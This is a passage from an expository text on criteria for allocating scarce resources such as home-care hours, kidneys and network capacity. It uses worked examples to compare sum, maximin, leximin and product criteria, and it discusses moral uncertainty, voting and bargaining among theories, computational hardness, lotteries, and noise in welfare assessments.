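An authority that had made all these choices might write: "Compare the welfare that each eligible client would have after receiving care, including help from other sources, rounded to whole points. Count clients individually and without weights. Choose the feasible allocation whose lowest level is highest. Break ties by the second-lowest level and so on, and draw lots if a tie remains." This criterion selects Q if everyone starts from zero, but P if the starting levels are 5, 10 and 60. To get Q in the second case, the authority would have to replace "the welfare that each eligible client would have after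 receiving care" with "each eligible client's gain from care".

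## Choosing a criterion when moral theories disagree

The home-care authority could specify leximin completely and still doubt that it is the right criterion. Its staff might find both Rawls and Harsanyi partly convincing. Philosophers call this moral uncertainty. The authority knows how much welfare A, B and C would have under each allocation, but it does not know how to weigh C's loss under P against the gains to A and B, and it cannot learn this by visiting the clients again.

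The system has to allocate care even when moral theories disagree. When people are unsure of the facts, they usually consider both how likely each possibility is and how much it matters. Some philosophers think we should handle moral uncertainty the same way.

### Weighing theories by credence

MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, defend this approach. A credence is a degree of belief, from 0 to 1, that a theory is right. An option's choiceworthiness is the strength of the reasons for choosing it according to a theory. If c₁, …, cₘ are the credences, the best option is the one with the highest expected choiceworthiness:

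EC(x) = c₁ × CW₁(x) + … + cₘ × CWₘ(x).

MacAskill and colleagues argue that it would be arbitrary to weigh probabilities against stakes for every kind of uncertain claim except moral ones. Suppose someone has 51% credence in a theory that permits an act and 49% in one on which it is gravely wrong, while the alternative is at worst slightly wrong. It seems reckless to choose the act just because it is a little more likely to be permissible.

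Suppose the authority has credence 0.6 in the sum theory, which scores an allocation by its total welfare, and 0.4 in the maximin theory, which scores it by the lowest welfare level in it.

| Theory | Credence | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 0.6 | 160 | 120 | 140 | 75 |
| Maximin | 0.4 | 10 | 30 | 20 | 25 |

With these scores, P has an expected choiceworthiness of 0.6 × 160 + 0.4 × 10 = 100, ahead of R with 92 and Q with 84. If we score the sum theory by average welfare instead of total welfare, it still ranks the allocations in the same order, but P, Q and R all have an expected choiceworthiness of 36.

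The two theories have no common unit. Let k be the number of points of total welfare that matter as much as one point on the lowest level. P is best if k is below 3, and Q is best if k is above 3. R is halfway between them on both scores, so it is never the only best option. Neither theory supplies a value for k, because the lowest level has no special importance under the sum theory and the total has none under maximin.

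The authority might try to find k from a case where the theories agree. Both favour giving C one more point. If this matters equally on both theories, k is 1 and P wins. Both also favour giving every client one more point, which raises the total by three and the lowest level by one. If that matters equally on both theories, k is 3 and the three allocations tie.

MacAskill and colleagues find the same problem when comparing utilitarianism with a version of the priority view that takes the square root of each person's lifetime welfare. In their example, a drug would give someone nine more years of life. If she is 16, her life goes from 16 to 25 on the utilitarian scale and from 4 to 5 on the prioritarian one, so a prioritarian unit seems to be worth nine utilitarian units. If she is 64, the prioritarian gain is only about half a unit, so a prioritarian unit seems to be worth about 18 utilitarian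 units.

### How far theories resemble people

The authority faced a similar problem when it tried to put A's and C's welfare on one scale. MacAskill and colleagues use this parallel to borrow methods from social choice theory. Theories take the place of people and choiceworthiness takes that of welfare, so maximising expected choiceworthiness corresponds to a weighted sum criterion. The weights are credences, so they can differ between theories, whereas people usually get equal weight.

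The parallel has limits. When the authority compares A's pain with C's, it can at least look for evidence, such as what each can no longer do. It is less clear what evidence could show that more is at stake in a decision under the sum theory than under maximin. Broome, who accepts comparisons between people, told one of the book's authors that the problem of comparing theories was "devastating" for accounts of this kind.

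The authority can treat a client unfairly by giving her interests too little weight, but it does not wrong a theory by giving it too little influence. The worry about false questionnaire answers does not apply to theories either. However, the information is more mixed. Kant's ethics arguably ranks murder as worse than lying, and lying as worse than failing to help, without implying how much worse, whereas utilitarianism also compares the sizes of these gaps.

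Maximin could be a theory of either kind. Its supporters agree that a lowest level of 30 is better than 20, and 20 better than 10, but they need not accept the table's assumption that the two improvements are equally important.

### A choice that depends on an option nobody wants

Range normalisation, which set each person's worst option to 0 and best to 1, can do the same for theories. The philosopher Ted Lockhart proposed this as a way to treat theories equally. The sum theory then gives P 1, R about 0.76, Q about 0.53 and S 0, while maximin gives Q 1, S 0.75, R 0.5 and P 0. The first row below shows the results of weighting these scores by credence. The second row shows the results if the authority deletes S, which both theories rank below Q.

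| Options | P | Q | R | S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.66 | 0.30 |
| Without S | 0.60 | 0.40 | 0.50 | |

Including S changes the choice from Q to P and lowers C's welfare from 30 to 10, even though nobody would have chosen S. S has by far the lowest total, so including it widens the sum theory's range from 40 to 85, while maximin's range stays at 20. Dividing by these ranges is equivalent to setting k at 2 without S and 4.25 with it, and the choice changes because the critical value of 3 lies between them.

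The deletion has this effect for any credence in the sum theory between 0.5 and 0.68. This is a problem because an authority that leans towards the sum theory without being sure of it will probably have a credence in that range. *Normative uncertainty and societal preferences* (2023) urges caution about using such methods because forming credences well remains notoriously difficult. It is also unclear whose credences a public body should use, since its staff will have different ones.

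MacAskill and colleagues reject range normalisation, but for a different reason. Suppose someone has 99% credence in a utilitarian theory whose values run from forcing 10 billion people to live in agony to saving 10 billion lives. She has 1% credence in an absolutist theory on which every act is either permissible or absolutely wrong. Range normalisation gives both theories the same range, so one lie is as bad on the second theory as forcing 10 billion people to live in agony is on the first. She therefore may not lie to a murderer at the door to save her family, even if her credence in absolutism is only one in a hundred million.

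Their alternative gives every theory the same variance, the average squared distance of its scores from their mean. They argue that this gives theories with equal credence equal influence. A theory that scores all options alike has no influence on the decision, so we can measure a theory's influence by how far its scores are from uniform. This distance is the standard deviation, the square root of the variance. The same normalisation follows from a separate argument, based on how much a small increase in a theory's credence improves the decision by that theory's own standard.

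In the home-care example, variance normalisation makes little difference. With all four options, the standard deviations are about 31.5 for the sum theory and 7.4 for maximin, so k is about 4.26 and Q wins. Without S, they are about 16.3 and 8.2, so k is 2 again and P wins.

A better formula will not resolve the disagreement between moral theories as long as their scales remain unrelated. Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem applies to theories as well as to people, so a rule that meets the other conditions, including Independence, must let one theory prevail whatever the others imply. Range and variance normalisation let more than one theory count, but they break Independence.

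MacAskill and colleagues accept this drawback, though they are unsure how serious it is. One defence they offer is that violating such conditions matters in elections because it encourages tactical voting, which moral theories cannot engage in. This defence works for an individual reflecting on her own choice. In a public authority, however, the staff who list the options have moral views too, and an official who favours Q could get it chosen by adding S to the list.

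The authority could prevent this by normalising each theory over all conceivable allocations instead of those on today's list. MacAskill and colleagues tentatively reject this approach, partly because nobody could survey all conceivable options. A home-care service can deal with that problem more easily than a person facing life's decisions in general, because it could calculate k from last year's cases, publish the figure and use it for every decision this year. Deleting S would then change nothing, although the authority would have to explain why last year's cases were the right ones to use.

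### Following the most credible theory

Another way to avoid comparing theories is to act on the one with the highest credence. Here that means P, with or without S. The rule satisfies Independence because it lets a single theory prevail, as the theorem requires.

However, which theory is most credible depends on how we count theories. Suppose the authority realises that its credence of 0.6 in the sum theory is split equally between two versions, one that counts a client's relatives and one that does not. Maximin, at 0.4, is now the most credible theory, so the choice changes from P to Q, even if both versions of the sum theory still favour P.

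Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman replied that two theories should count as one if we are certain that they will never recommend different acts. MacAskill and colleagues answered with a case that is relevant to any authority considering the alpha-fair family. Someone has 2% credence in utilitarianism and 98% in the priority view, but she is unsure how much priority to give the worse off, so she divides the 98% equally among 98 weighting functions. These functions recommend different acts in a few rare cases, so they count as separate theories with 1% each. Utilitarianism is then her most credible theory, and she has to follow it even when all 98 of the others agree that she should not.

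She could instead choose the option most likely to be right, adding up the credence of the theories that recommend each one. This removes the problem of counting theories but ignores how each theory ranks the options below its first choice. MacAskill and colleagues object to this using the case of a judge with three possible verdicts, and the home-care criteria have the same pattern. Suppose the authority has 35% credence in the sum theory, 34% in the product theory and 31% in maximin, and that the options are P, Q and R. The sum theory ranks them P > R > Q, the product theory R > Q > P, and maximin Q > R > P. P is the most likely to be best, but theories with 65% of the credence rank it last, while all three theories rank R first or second.

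### Voting among theories

The Borda rule, a voting method, takes these lower places into account. An option's score under a theory is the number of options ranked below it minus the number ranked above it. The authority multiplies each score by its credence in that theory, then adds up the results for each option. In the case just described, R wins with 0.68, ahead of Q with −0.08 and P with −0.60. MacAskill and colleagues recommend the rule for theories that only rank options, since it doesn't require information about how much better one option is than another.

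Critics can object that it adds such information anyway, because it treats every step in a ranking as equally large. If credence is split 0.6 to 0.4 between the sum and maximin theories, P and Q tie when all four allocations are available. If the credence in the sum theory falls to 0.55, Q wins by 0.8 to 0.3. Deleting S then makes P win by 0.2 to −0.2. This happens because the maximin theory ranks Q first and P last, and including S puts one more step between them.

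In *Borda's Rule and Arrow's Independence Condition*, Maskin defends this kind of sensitivity, arguing that Independence is too strict because it stops a rule from responding to how intense people's preferences are. He proposes a relaxed version and shows that only the Borda rule satisfies it together with several other conditions that virtually all voting rules meet. In an election, the number of candidates a voter places between two others may show how strongly she prefers one to the other, but it is harder to see why a plan that gives everybody 25 points should be evidence of how much better Q is than P on the maximin theory.

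The result also depends on how the authority lists its options. P and Q tied at credences of 0.6 and 0.4, but if the authority lists S twice, once with Tuesday visits and once with Wednesday visits, Q wins by 1.6 to 0.8. MacAskill and colleagues propose giving each option a size, so that the two versions of S share the size S had before. This restores the tie and protects variance normalisation from the same problem. But someone has to decide the sizes, and it is far from obvious how large S should be compared with P. If the authority bases the sizes on how many timetables would produce each allocation, the staff roster will affect which allocation is chosen.

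Many voting theorists prefer methods that choose whichever option beats every other in one-to-one contests. With two theories, the more credible theory determines the result of every contest, so these methods select P. With more theories, new evidence for one theory can make these methods switch to an option that the theory ranks lower. MacAskill and colleagues give the example of a military commander who has some credence in each of five theories. When her credence in one theory rises from 1/16 to 1/4, one such method switches from the option that theory ranks second to the one it ranks third. They prefer the Borda rule mainly because, for any pair of options, raising the credence in a theory never reverses the rule's ranking in favor of the option that theory ranks lower.

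### Bargaining between theories

The philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested imagining a parliament in which each theory has delegates in proportion to its credence. If the delegates decide by simple majority, the 60 for the sum theory win every vote and the 40 for maximin have no influence. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, prefer proportional chances voting, where an option's chance of adoption equals its share of the votes. If the delegates make no deal, P would have a 60% chance and Q a 40% chance.

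The delegates then have a reason to compromise. If a lottery's value on each theory is its average score, this one scores 144 on the sum theory and 18 on maximin. An allocation with a total of 150 and a lowest level of 20 would be better on both theories, so the delegates should agree to it. R does not qualify, because its total of 140 is below the lottery's 144.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, find the parliamentary idea badly underspecified and make it precise with John Nash's solution to bargaining problems. This is the product criterion applied to theories. For each option, it raises each theory's gain over a fallback, the outcome if there is no agreement, to the power of the credence in that theory. It then multiplies the results and selects the option with the largest product. Multiplying a theory's scores by a constant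 does not change the choice, so the authority does not need to know k.

It does need to know the fallback. The table shows the choice among the allocations for three possibilities.

| Fallback | With S | Without S |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody gets care | Q | Q |
| The worst available score on each theory | Q | R |
| A lottery with 60% for P and 40% for Q | No agreement, so the lottery decides | No agreement, so the lottery decides |

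With no care as the fallback, Q scores 120^0.6 × 30^0.4, or about 69, compared with 64 for R and 53 for P. S has no influence on this result. But no care is an odd fallback when moral theories conflict, since both theories condemn it. Using the worst available scores as the fallback lets S affect the result again. The lottery is the most natural of the three fallbacks because it reflects the credences, but here it leaves nothing to bargain over.

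Bargaining also gives different results depending on whether it covers each decision separately or all of them together. When it covers many cases, a supporter of maximin could accept P where the worst-off client would lose little, in return for Q where she would lose a lot. This seems sensible, but the authority would then have to forecast its future cases before deciding today's. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt conclude that it is an open question whether bargaining is better than maximising expected choiceworthiness with a suitable normalisation.

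An authority could also divide the resource. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant observe that philanthropists already distribute billions of dollars by giving each charity a share that matches their credence in the theories that recommend it, and they develop a bargaining account that supports the practice. If care hours are divisible and welfare changes in proportion to them, a mixture of 60% of P and 40% of Q would leave A with 74 points, B with 52 and C with 18. C would be certain to get 18 points, instead of having a 60% chance of 10 and a 40% chance of 30. This method doesn't work for resources that can't be divided, such as a kidney or a flat.

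### Authorisation instead of truth

All these methods treat the authority as if it were a person trying to do what is right. In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), however, the philosopher Iason Gabriel argued that the main task for AI systems in general is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to find the true moral theory. A home-care authority spends public money and makes decisions that its clients cannot easily escape, so it may owe them a criterion that the public has authorised, whatever credences its staff have.

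A legislature could choose the criterion, a citizens' assembly could recommend one, or the people affected could help design it. Shirali, Finocchiaro and Abebe, in *Participatory Objective Design via Preference Elicitation*, develop the third option for systems that divide resources. Normally, people tell such a system how much they value each item, and the designer decides what to maximise. In their version, people also report how much they care about other objectives, such as reducing inequality.

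They model this by letting person i value an allocation at

vᵢ = uᵢ − αᵢ × Dᵢ − βᵢ × Lᵢ,

where uᵢ is the person's own welfare. Dᵢ adds up how far i is behind each person who is better off and divides by the number of other people, and Lᵢ does the same for i's lead over those who are worse off. The designer then maximises the sum of these values. Shirali and colleagues show that the resulting loss in ordinary total welfare, as a proportion, grows at most linearly with people's aversion to inequality, however many people take part. The loss to a single individual, however, can grow in proportion to the number of participants.

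If A, B and C all report an α of 0.4 and a β of 0.3, the values add up to 104 for P, 105 for R and 106 for Q, so the system chooses Q. Q's ordinary total welfare is 40 points lower than P's, and its total of the new values is two points higher. If all three instead report an α of 0.3 and a β of 0.2, P wins by 120 to 110. If only C objects to inequality, with an α of 0.5, P still wins, by 127.5 to 112.5.

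The clients' answers affect how much inequality counts, but the designer has already decided to add up those answers, which is the sum criterion again. Suppose the designer applies maximin to the answers instead. When everyone reports 0.4 and 0.3, the lowest value is 24 under Q and 25 under S, so maximin picks S even though C loses five points, because her dislike of being behind the others outweighs that loss. The framework allows other ways of combining people's values, but it doesn't determine which one the authority should use.

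If citizens vote on the criterion, the result also depends on the voting rule. Suppose the earlier credences of 35%, 34% and 31% are shares of the electorate. If each citizen votes for one criterion, the sum criterion wins. If citizens rank the three criteria as the theories ranked P, R and Q, with the product criterion always first or second, the Borda rule selects the product criterion. Arrow's theorem applies to citizens' rankings of criteria just as it does to their rankings of allocations.

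Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that combining preferences is the right aim. They want the people affected to negotiate standards suited to a system's role, and they distinguish a person's judgement about such a standard from what that person prefers overall. A might prefer P for his own sake and still agree that a care service should protect clients in C's position, so it is better to ask him what the service is for than which allocation he likes. Such deliberation can narrow a disagreement, but participants who still disagree when the budget is due will have to vote.

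The political reply therefore moves the aggregation problem to a better stage, the vote on the criterion, but does not remove it. The legislature combines people's views once, before anyone knows which clients will be affected, and the criterion it adopts then applies to every case. Maximin, for example, ranks Q above P whether or not S is on the list. An irrelevant alternative could still affect the vote, but an official could no longer change C's care by adding one to the list.

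An equal say also makes more sense for citizens than for theories, because citizens can have a claim to it. People who lose a fair vote can have reason to accept the result without believing that it is morally right. But a majority could authorise a rule that neglects people like C, and people with dementia are unlikely to be well represented in a consultation, so equality law and basic entitlements have to limit what a vote can authorise.

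Laws also tend to be vague. A statute that requires the authority to "give priority to those in greatest need while making efficient use of resources" combines the aims of maximin and the sum but doesn't specify k, so the programmer has to choose it.

### One criterion, several, or only where they agree

An authority with a mandate this vague can adopt a single criterion, act only where the plausible criteria agree, or blend them.

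A single criterion is the easiest to explain and to check. If the authority adopts the sum criterion, anyone can work out that it should choose P. But a single criterion ignores other reasonable views, even when the choice matters much more according to those views. The sum criterion would still favor P if C's level were 0 under P and 40 under Q, as long as P had the higher total.

Acting only where the criteria agree avoids taking sides, but it settles very little. The sum and maximin criteria agree only that Q ranks above S. Adding the equality criterion removes this agreement too, because that criterion ranks the four allocations in the reverse order of the sum.

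Eckersley, who favours leaving such comparisons open, points out that a person who cannot choose between two outcomes may be torn between objectives rather than indifferent or uncertain. The systems he describes treat a failure to choose as either indifference or uncertainty. He suggests that a system could instead ask a human or search harder for a clearly better option. Searching harder is good advice for the home-care authority, because a revised timetable might produce an allocation with a higher total than P and a higher lowest level than Q. If the system finds no such allocation, an official has to choose between P, Q and R, and will need some criterion to do it.

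Blending gives an answer in every case. As Eckersley objects, every way of trading theories off, including a parliament, contains some version of the exchange-rate problem, but the problem does less harm if the authority sets the rate openly and in advance. The authority could score each allocation by its total welfare plus w times the welfare of its worst-off client. P then wins if w is below 2 and Q wins if it is above 2, and S has no effect on the comparison. A legislature can debate w without agreeing on anybody's credences, by asking how much total welfare it would give up to raise the worst-off client by one point.

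A rate that suits three clients may not suit 300. Eckersley warns that a fixed exchange rate between total and average welfare can make one of them irrelevant as the population grows. The same is true of a fixed rate between total welfare and the lowest level. With 100 times as many clients, the total would be about 100 times as large while the lowest level stayed in the same range, so a w of 2 would give the worst-off client almost no special priority. The authority can avoid this by using average welfare instead of total welfare, which gives the formula with γ described earlier.

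## Turning the criterion into decisions over time and under uncertainty

Once the authority has chosen a criterion, its programmer has to turn it into a calculation. With only P, Q, R and S to compare, a program could score each allocation and pick the best. But a real service can divide its hours in millions of ways, so the program has to find the best allocation without scoring them all. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (Chen and Hooker, 2021) describes one common arrangement. A model first predicts the information the optimiser needs about each person, such as how much they would gain, and the optimiser then uses these predictions to choose the allocation.

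### How a program handles each criterion

Suppose the authority has 12 hours of care for A, B and C, who would all have zero welfare without it. Each hour adds 6 points for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, and C can use at most 3 hours. Let a, b and c be the hours each client gets.

Under the sum criterion, the program maximises 6a + 3b + 2c, subject to a + b + c ≤ 12 and c ≤ 3. This is a linear program, which standard software solves quickly even with many thousands of clients.

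The minimum of several numbers is not a linear function, but programmers can express it in linear form by adding a variable, t. For maximin, the program maximises t while requiring that 6a, 3b and 2c are each at least t. It can raise t only to 6, because C cannot use more than three hours. A needs one hour and B needs two to reach the same level. That leaves six hours, which the program can leave unused without lowering t.

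Leximin takes several rounds, the first of which solves the maximin problem. The program then finds that C cannot rise any further, fixes C at 6, and raises t again for A and B until both reach 18. With divisible resources like these, it needs at most one round per client.

For the product criterion, the program maximises log 6a + log 3b + log 2c, which ranks allocations the same way as the product. Because the logarithm flattens out as its input grows, a program that keeps making small improvements will reach the best allocation instead of stopping at a worse one.

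| Criterion | Hours for A, B, C | Welfare of A, B, C |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | 12, 0, 0 | 72, 0, 0 |
| Maximin | At least 1, 2, 3 | At least 6 each |
| Leximin | 3, 6, 3 | 18, 18, 6 |
| Product | 4.5, 4.5, 3 | 27, 13.5, 6 |

### Goods that cannot be divided

Indivisible items, such as flats and kidneys, make some criteria much harder to compute. If a person's welfare is the total value of the items they get, the sum criterion remains easy, because the program can give each item to whoever values it most. *Reducing Leximin Fairness to Utilitarian Optimization* (Hartman, Aumann and colleagues, 2024) points out that maximin is NP-hard in this case, which means that nobody knows an algorithm that solves every large case in a reasonable time, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. Under maximin, the program cannot decide about one item at a time, because whether A should get an item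 depends on who gets the other items.

Accepting an approximate answer helps only partly. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Santa Claus and Weighted Nash Social Welfare with Subadditive Valuations*, cite a proof that it is NP-hard even to guarantee the worst-off person 51% of the best level achievable. Their own algorithm's guarantee weakens with the square root of the number of people, so it is ten times weaker for 10,000 people than for 100. Giving up on a few people does not solve the problem either. *Scheduling Problems with Constrained Rejections* (2025) proves that even when some allocation gives everyone at least T, it is still NP-hard to find one that brings all but a small fixed fraction of people close to T.

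The product criterion is also hard to maximise exactly, but it is easier to approximate. For items whose values add up, Chen and colleagues cite an algorithm that always gets within a factor of about 1.45 of the best geometric mean (the nth root of the product for n people), however many people there are. This helps in practice with very large problems, but it does not make the criterion fairer.

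These results all concern worst cases, and a service's actual problem may be much easier. Optimisation software often reports an upper limit along with its best answer, so the authority can check how much better, at most, the worst-off person could have done.

Leximin needs a different procedure here, because there may be no particular client whose level can be fixed. Suppose the only two allocations give clients A and B either 1 and 3 points or 3 and 1. The lowest level is 1 in both, but either client could get 3. Hartman and colleagues build on a method that doesn't need to identify such a client. It maximizes the lowest level, then maximizes the sum of the two lowest levels without reducing the first result, and so on.

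They also show that lotteries can make the problem tractable. Their method takes a program that maximises weighted sums of welfare, runs it many times, and combines the results into a lottery that is optimal under leximin. However, it applies leximin to expected welfare, so people who lose the draw may still get nothing.

### Fair chances or fair outcomes

Ex ante evaluation of an allocation uses people's expected welfare before chance resolves, while ex post evaluation uses the welfare they end up with. The choice between them can matter as much as the choice of criterion.

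In a kidney exchange, patients whose willing donors are incompatible with them swap donors with other patients. *Optimizing for Fairness in Generalized Kidney Exchange* (Chang, Khare and Shmoys, 2026) gives an example with four patients, in which either patients 1 and 2 can swap, or patients 2, 3 and 4 can. If a lottery chooses the three-way swap with probability x, the chances of a transplant for patients 1 to 4 are 1 − x, 1, x and x. Applied to these chances, the sum criterion sets x to 1, the product criterion sets it to 2/3, and leximin sets it to 1/2.

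If we apply leximin to the outcomes instead, it always chooses the three-way swap, which leaves one patient without a kidney instead of two. Patient 1 therefore has an even chance of a kidney under leximin ex ante and no chance under leximin ex post. The even lottery produces 2.5 transplants on average instead of 3. Chang and colleagues prove that, in exchanges limited to two-way and three-way swaps, including any given patient who could take part in a swap never reduces the number of transplants by more than three, however many patients there are.

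In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond used a lottery to criticise Harsanyi's argument for the sum criterion. Suppose there is one kidney, and A and B would benefit equally from it. Harsanyi's authority is indifferent between giving it to A and giving it to B, so it must also be indifferent between giving it to A and tossing a coin, since the expected total is the same. Diamond thought tossing a coin was better because it gives B a fair chance. He therefore rejected Harsanyi's assumption that the authority's own preferences should follow expected utility theory, under which a lottery between two equally good outcomes is no better than either of them.

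One reply is that being denied a fair chance is itself bad for B. If so, losing a draw and being passed over are different outcomes, and Harsanyi's authority can prefer the coin toss. But this works only if the welfare measure records how the authority treated people, which a questionnaire about washing and dressing does not. Another reply is that lotteries are useful only because they prevent favouritism. A draw would still matter then, because kidney exchange software returns a single solution, as Chang and colleagues note, so arbitrary features of the program can determine which patients it includes.

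Diamond's view holds that tossing a coin is better than simply giving A the kidney, which also raises the question of why the allocator shouldn't toss again if A wins. Mark Machina discussed this in 1989 with the example of a mother who tosses a coin to decide which of her two children gets a treat. When the loser asks for another toss, she can reply that he has already had his chance. This is a sensible answer, but an allocator can apply it only if it keeps a record of past lotteries.

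The best argument for judging ex post is that people have to live with outcomes, not with chances. Suppose the authority can give A and C 50 points each, or toss a coin that leaves one of them with 92 and the other with 10. Each expects 51 points from the coin toss, so an authority applying maximin ex ante would choose it. But one of them will end up with 10 points however the coin lands, so the authority knows in advance that maximin will rank the result below 50 each.

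An authority that judges ex post would overrule A and C, who may both want the gamble. The sum criterion avoids this conflict because the total is 102 however the coin lands, compared with 100 without the gamble. Harsanyi's theorem implies that only weighted sums can always respect such unanimous preferences while following expected utility theory.

Pardeshi, Foubert and Singh (2026), in *Online Social Welfare Function-based Resource Allocation*, choose the ex ante approach for two reasons. First, when there are fewer places than people, somebody always gets nothing, so maximin applied to the outcomes of a single round rates all the options equally. Second, if the system repeats the same lottery many times, people's expected welfare approximates their long-run average. The second reason is convincing for weekly tutoring sessions, but much less so for kidney transplants, because few patients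 need one repeatedly.

### Decisions that repeat

An allocator that makes repeated decisions has to combine welfare across people, over time and across possible outcomes, and the order can change the result. Hall and colleagues show this with a task that has to be done twice. Each time, the system can assign it to one of two people, who bears a burden of 10, or split it, so that each bears a burden of 8. Because smaller burdens are better, maximin becomes minimax, which minimises the larger burden.

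The table shows how four policies score under four ways of applying minimax. Lower is better.

| What minimax compares | Always split | Take turns | New coin each time | One coin for who goes first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual costs at each stage | 16 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Expected totals | 16 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Actual totals | 16 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

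(For stages, the table adds the two scores. For actual costs, it averages over the possible results of the coin.)

The new coin scores 10, 15 or 20, depending on which costs minimax compares. Before each toss, both people have an expected cost of 5, so comparing expected costs at each stage gives 5 per toss and 10 overall. Comparing actual costs at each stage gives 20, because one person always bears a cost of 10. Comparing expected totals gives 10, since each person expects to bear 10 over the two tosses. Comparing actual totals gives 15 on average, because half of the time the same person loses both tosses and bears 20, and otherwise each person bears 10.

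Under the sum criterion, the order makes no difference. Splitting always costs 32 in total, and every other policy costs 20.

The right version of minimax depends on whether later help can make up for earlier harm. If a client gets less help with cleaning this week, more help next week may satisfy her, so the authority can look at total harm over time. But a client who needs insulin must be protected every day, so in her case the authority should look at the actual harm at each stage.

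Flipping a new coin for each task also becomes less unfair in relative terms as the number of tasks grows. With two tasks, the larger actual total averages 50% more than the total from taking turns. With 100 tasks, it averages about 540, only 8% more than the 500 from taking turns.

Hall and colleagues also simulated a bus operator that uses maximin to share its spare buses between a city and a suburb over a week. The versions based on expected benefits nearly equalised the two areas in a typical week but left a large gap when demand in the city was high every day. The version based on actual totals greatly reduced the gap in both kinds of week, because it kept track of past benefits and compensated the area that was behind.

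This requires the program to store each person's total so far and treat it as part of the current situation, whereas the other three versions can work from present conditions and the date. The authority then has to decide how far back the record should go. It would be odd to give a client fewer hours now because she had extra help ten years ago.

A plan that is fair over time can also lead to unfair outcomes if the system keeps revising it. Many control systems plan several steps ahead, carry out the first step and then plan again. In a simulation of households sharing a power grid, Hall and colleagues found that the maximin plan gave one household no grid energy at first and made up for it later. If the system makes a similar plan at every step, that household may never be compensated. In another simulation, where they reduced the capacity of a power line, the maximin plan spread the burden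 across all households. After repeated replanning, however, the household most affected was worse off than under the sum criterion, and total costs were 13% higher. An authority that uses such a system should therefore check what people actually receive over time.

### Why maximin is sensitive to noise

All these calculations assume that the system knows everyone's welfare. Suppose 100 clients all have welfare of 50, and each assessment has a random error with a standard deviation of 10. If the errors follow a bell curve, the lowest reading will be about 25 on average. A system using maximin would prioritize that client, even though she is no worse off than anyone else. With 1,000 clients, the lowest reading would average about 18. The average of the 100 readings is far more reliable, with a standard deviation of only 1, because most of the errors cancel out.

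The noise can also hide someone who really is worse off. If C has 35 points and the other 99 clients have 50, C will have the lowest reading only about 18% of the time.

Pardeshi and colleagues use limits on how much errors can change a criterion's score. For maximin, the score never moves by more than the largest error in anyone's number, but that error tends to grow with the number of clients. Models that predict welfare can have the same problem, because their designers usually train them to be accurate on average, while maximin depends on the lowest prediction.

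The authority could assess everyone four times and average the results. If the errors are independent, this halves the standard deviation of the error and raises C's chance of having the lowest reading to about 68%, but it takes 300 extra assessments. Reassessing only the ten clients with the lowest readings would take far fewer, but would miss C about 40% of the time. Neither approach corrects for bias in the questionnaire.

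Statisticians often use shrinkage, which moves each reading towards the group average. If people's true welfare varies as much as the errors do, the best estimate is halfway between the reading and the average, so a reading of 25 becomes 37.5 when the average is 50. This keeps the system from overreacting to a very low reading. But if all the readings are equally reliable, shrinkage doesn't change their order, so the same client still comes last. It also makes people with unusually severe needs look less badly off than they are.

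Another option is to change the criterion so that the system maximises the average welfare of the worst-off tenth of clients instead of the lowest level. In the example with 100 equal clients, this average would be about 33 instead of 25, and no single error would determine the result. However, the system could then let the worst-off client lose ten points if the other nine in that group gained two each. An authority that chose maximin to prevent this kind of trade should probably pay for better assessments before changing the criterion.

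### Learning who benefits while allocating

Some services can learn how much people benefit only by helping them and observing the results. Pardeshi and colleagues study a system that distributes k identical places among n people in each round, with at most one place per person. Each person's average benefit from a place is unknown, and anyone who doesn't get a place receives zero benefit in that round. The system chooses each person's probability of getting a place and applies its criterion to their expected benefits.

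The best probabilities depend heavily on the criterion. Suppose a single place is worth 30 points to A and 10 to B. The sum criterion always gives it to A, and the product criterion gives each an even chance. Maximin gives B the place 75% of the time, so that both expect 7.5 points.

The algorithm, called SWF-UCB, first gives everyone a turn. It then keeps a range of plausible values for each person's average benefit that narrows as it observes more results. In every round, it sets each person's probability of being selected as if everyone's average benefit were at the top of their range, draws the recipients and updates the ranges.

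Under the sum criterion, this optimism makes the system try people it knows little about. Under maximin, it can make the system try them less. If A's benefit could plausibly be as high as 50 points and the system already knows B's, A's probability falls from 1/4 to 1/6. A's true expected benefit then falls from 7.5 points to 5, and the system learns about A more slowly.

The algorithm still works for maximin in the long run. Pardeshi and colleagues prove that its total shortfall relative to the best fixed probabilities grows at most in proportion to n + √(nkT) over T rounds, ignoring logarithmic factors. After many rounds, quadrupling their number roughly halves the upper bound on the average shortfall per round. In their experiments, the shortfall was greatest when the number of places was neither very small nor close to the number of people.

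The authority can use the same ranges to decide when it has learned enough. It calculates the best achievable score twice, first with everyone's benefit at the bottom of their range and then with everyone's at the top. These two scores are lower and upper limits on the true best score. The limits hold with a chosen probability, such as 95%, however often the authority checks them, so it can stop learning once they are close enough together.

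These guarantees assume that people's average benefits do not change. Home-care clients often become frailer, so the authority would have to discard old observations or give them less weight. The ranges would then stay wider, and the system would keep making some allocations based on poor information about the clients.

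## Allocation systems that have run on a named criterion

Several allocators have followed an explicit criterion in daily use, some for decades. The table lists the main cases. The classroom and homelessness services cases are tests that researchers ran on real data, not records of a service that adopted the criterion.

| What the system divides | What stands for welfare | Criterion |
|---|---|---|
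| Capacity on data networks | Data rate | Leximin or product |
| Seats on citizens' assemblies | Chance of selection | Leximin |
| Unused classrooms (test) | Chance of getting a suitable site | Leximin |
| Rooms in a shared flat | Value of the room minus the rent | Maximin, after ruling out envy |
| Household goods | Points | Product |
| Donated livers in the UK | Predicted days of life gained | Sum, one liver at a time |
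| Donated lungs in the US | Points for several factors | Weighted total for each patient |
| Homelessness services (test) | Predicted risk of becoming homeless again | Sum compared with leximin |

### Data networks

When several connections share a cable, the network has to limit their speeds. Under what engineers call max-min fairness, speeding up any connection would mean slowing down another that is already as slow or slower. Despite the name, this is leximin, because the network keeps raising the other speeds after the slowest connection has reached its limit.

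Suppose two cables run end to end, and each can carry 12 megabits per second. One long connection uses both cables, and two short connections use one cable each.

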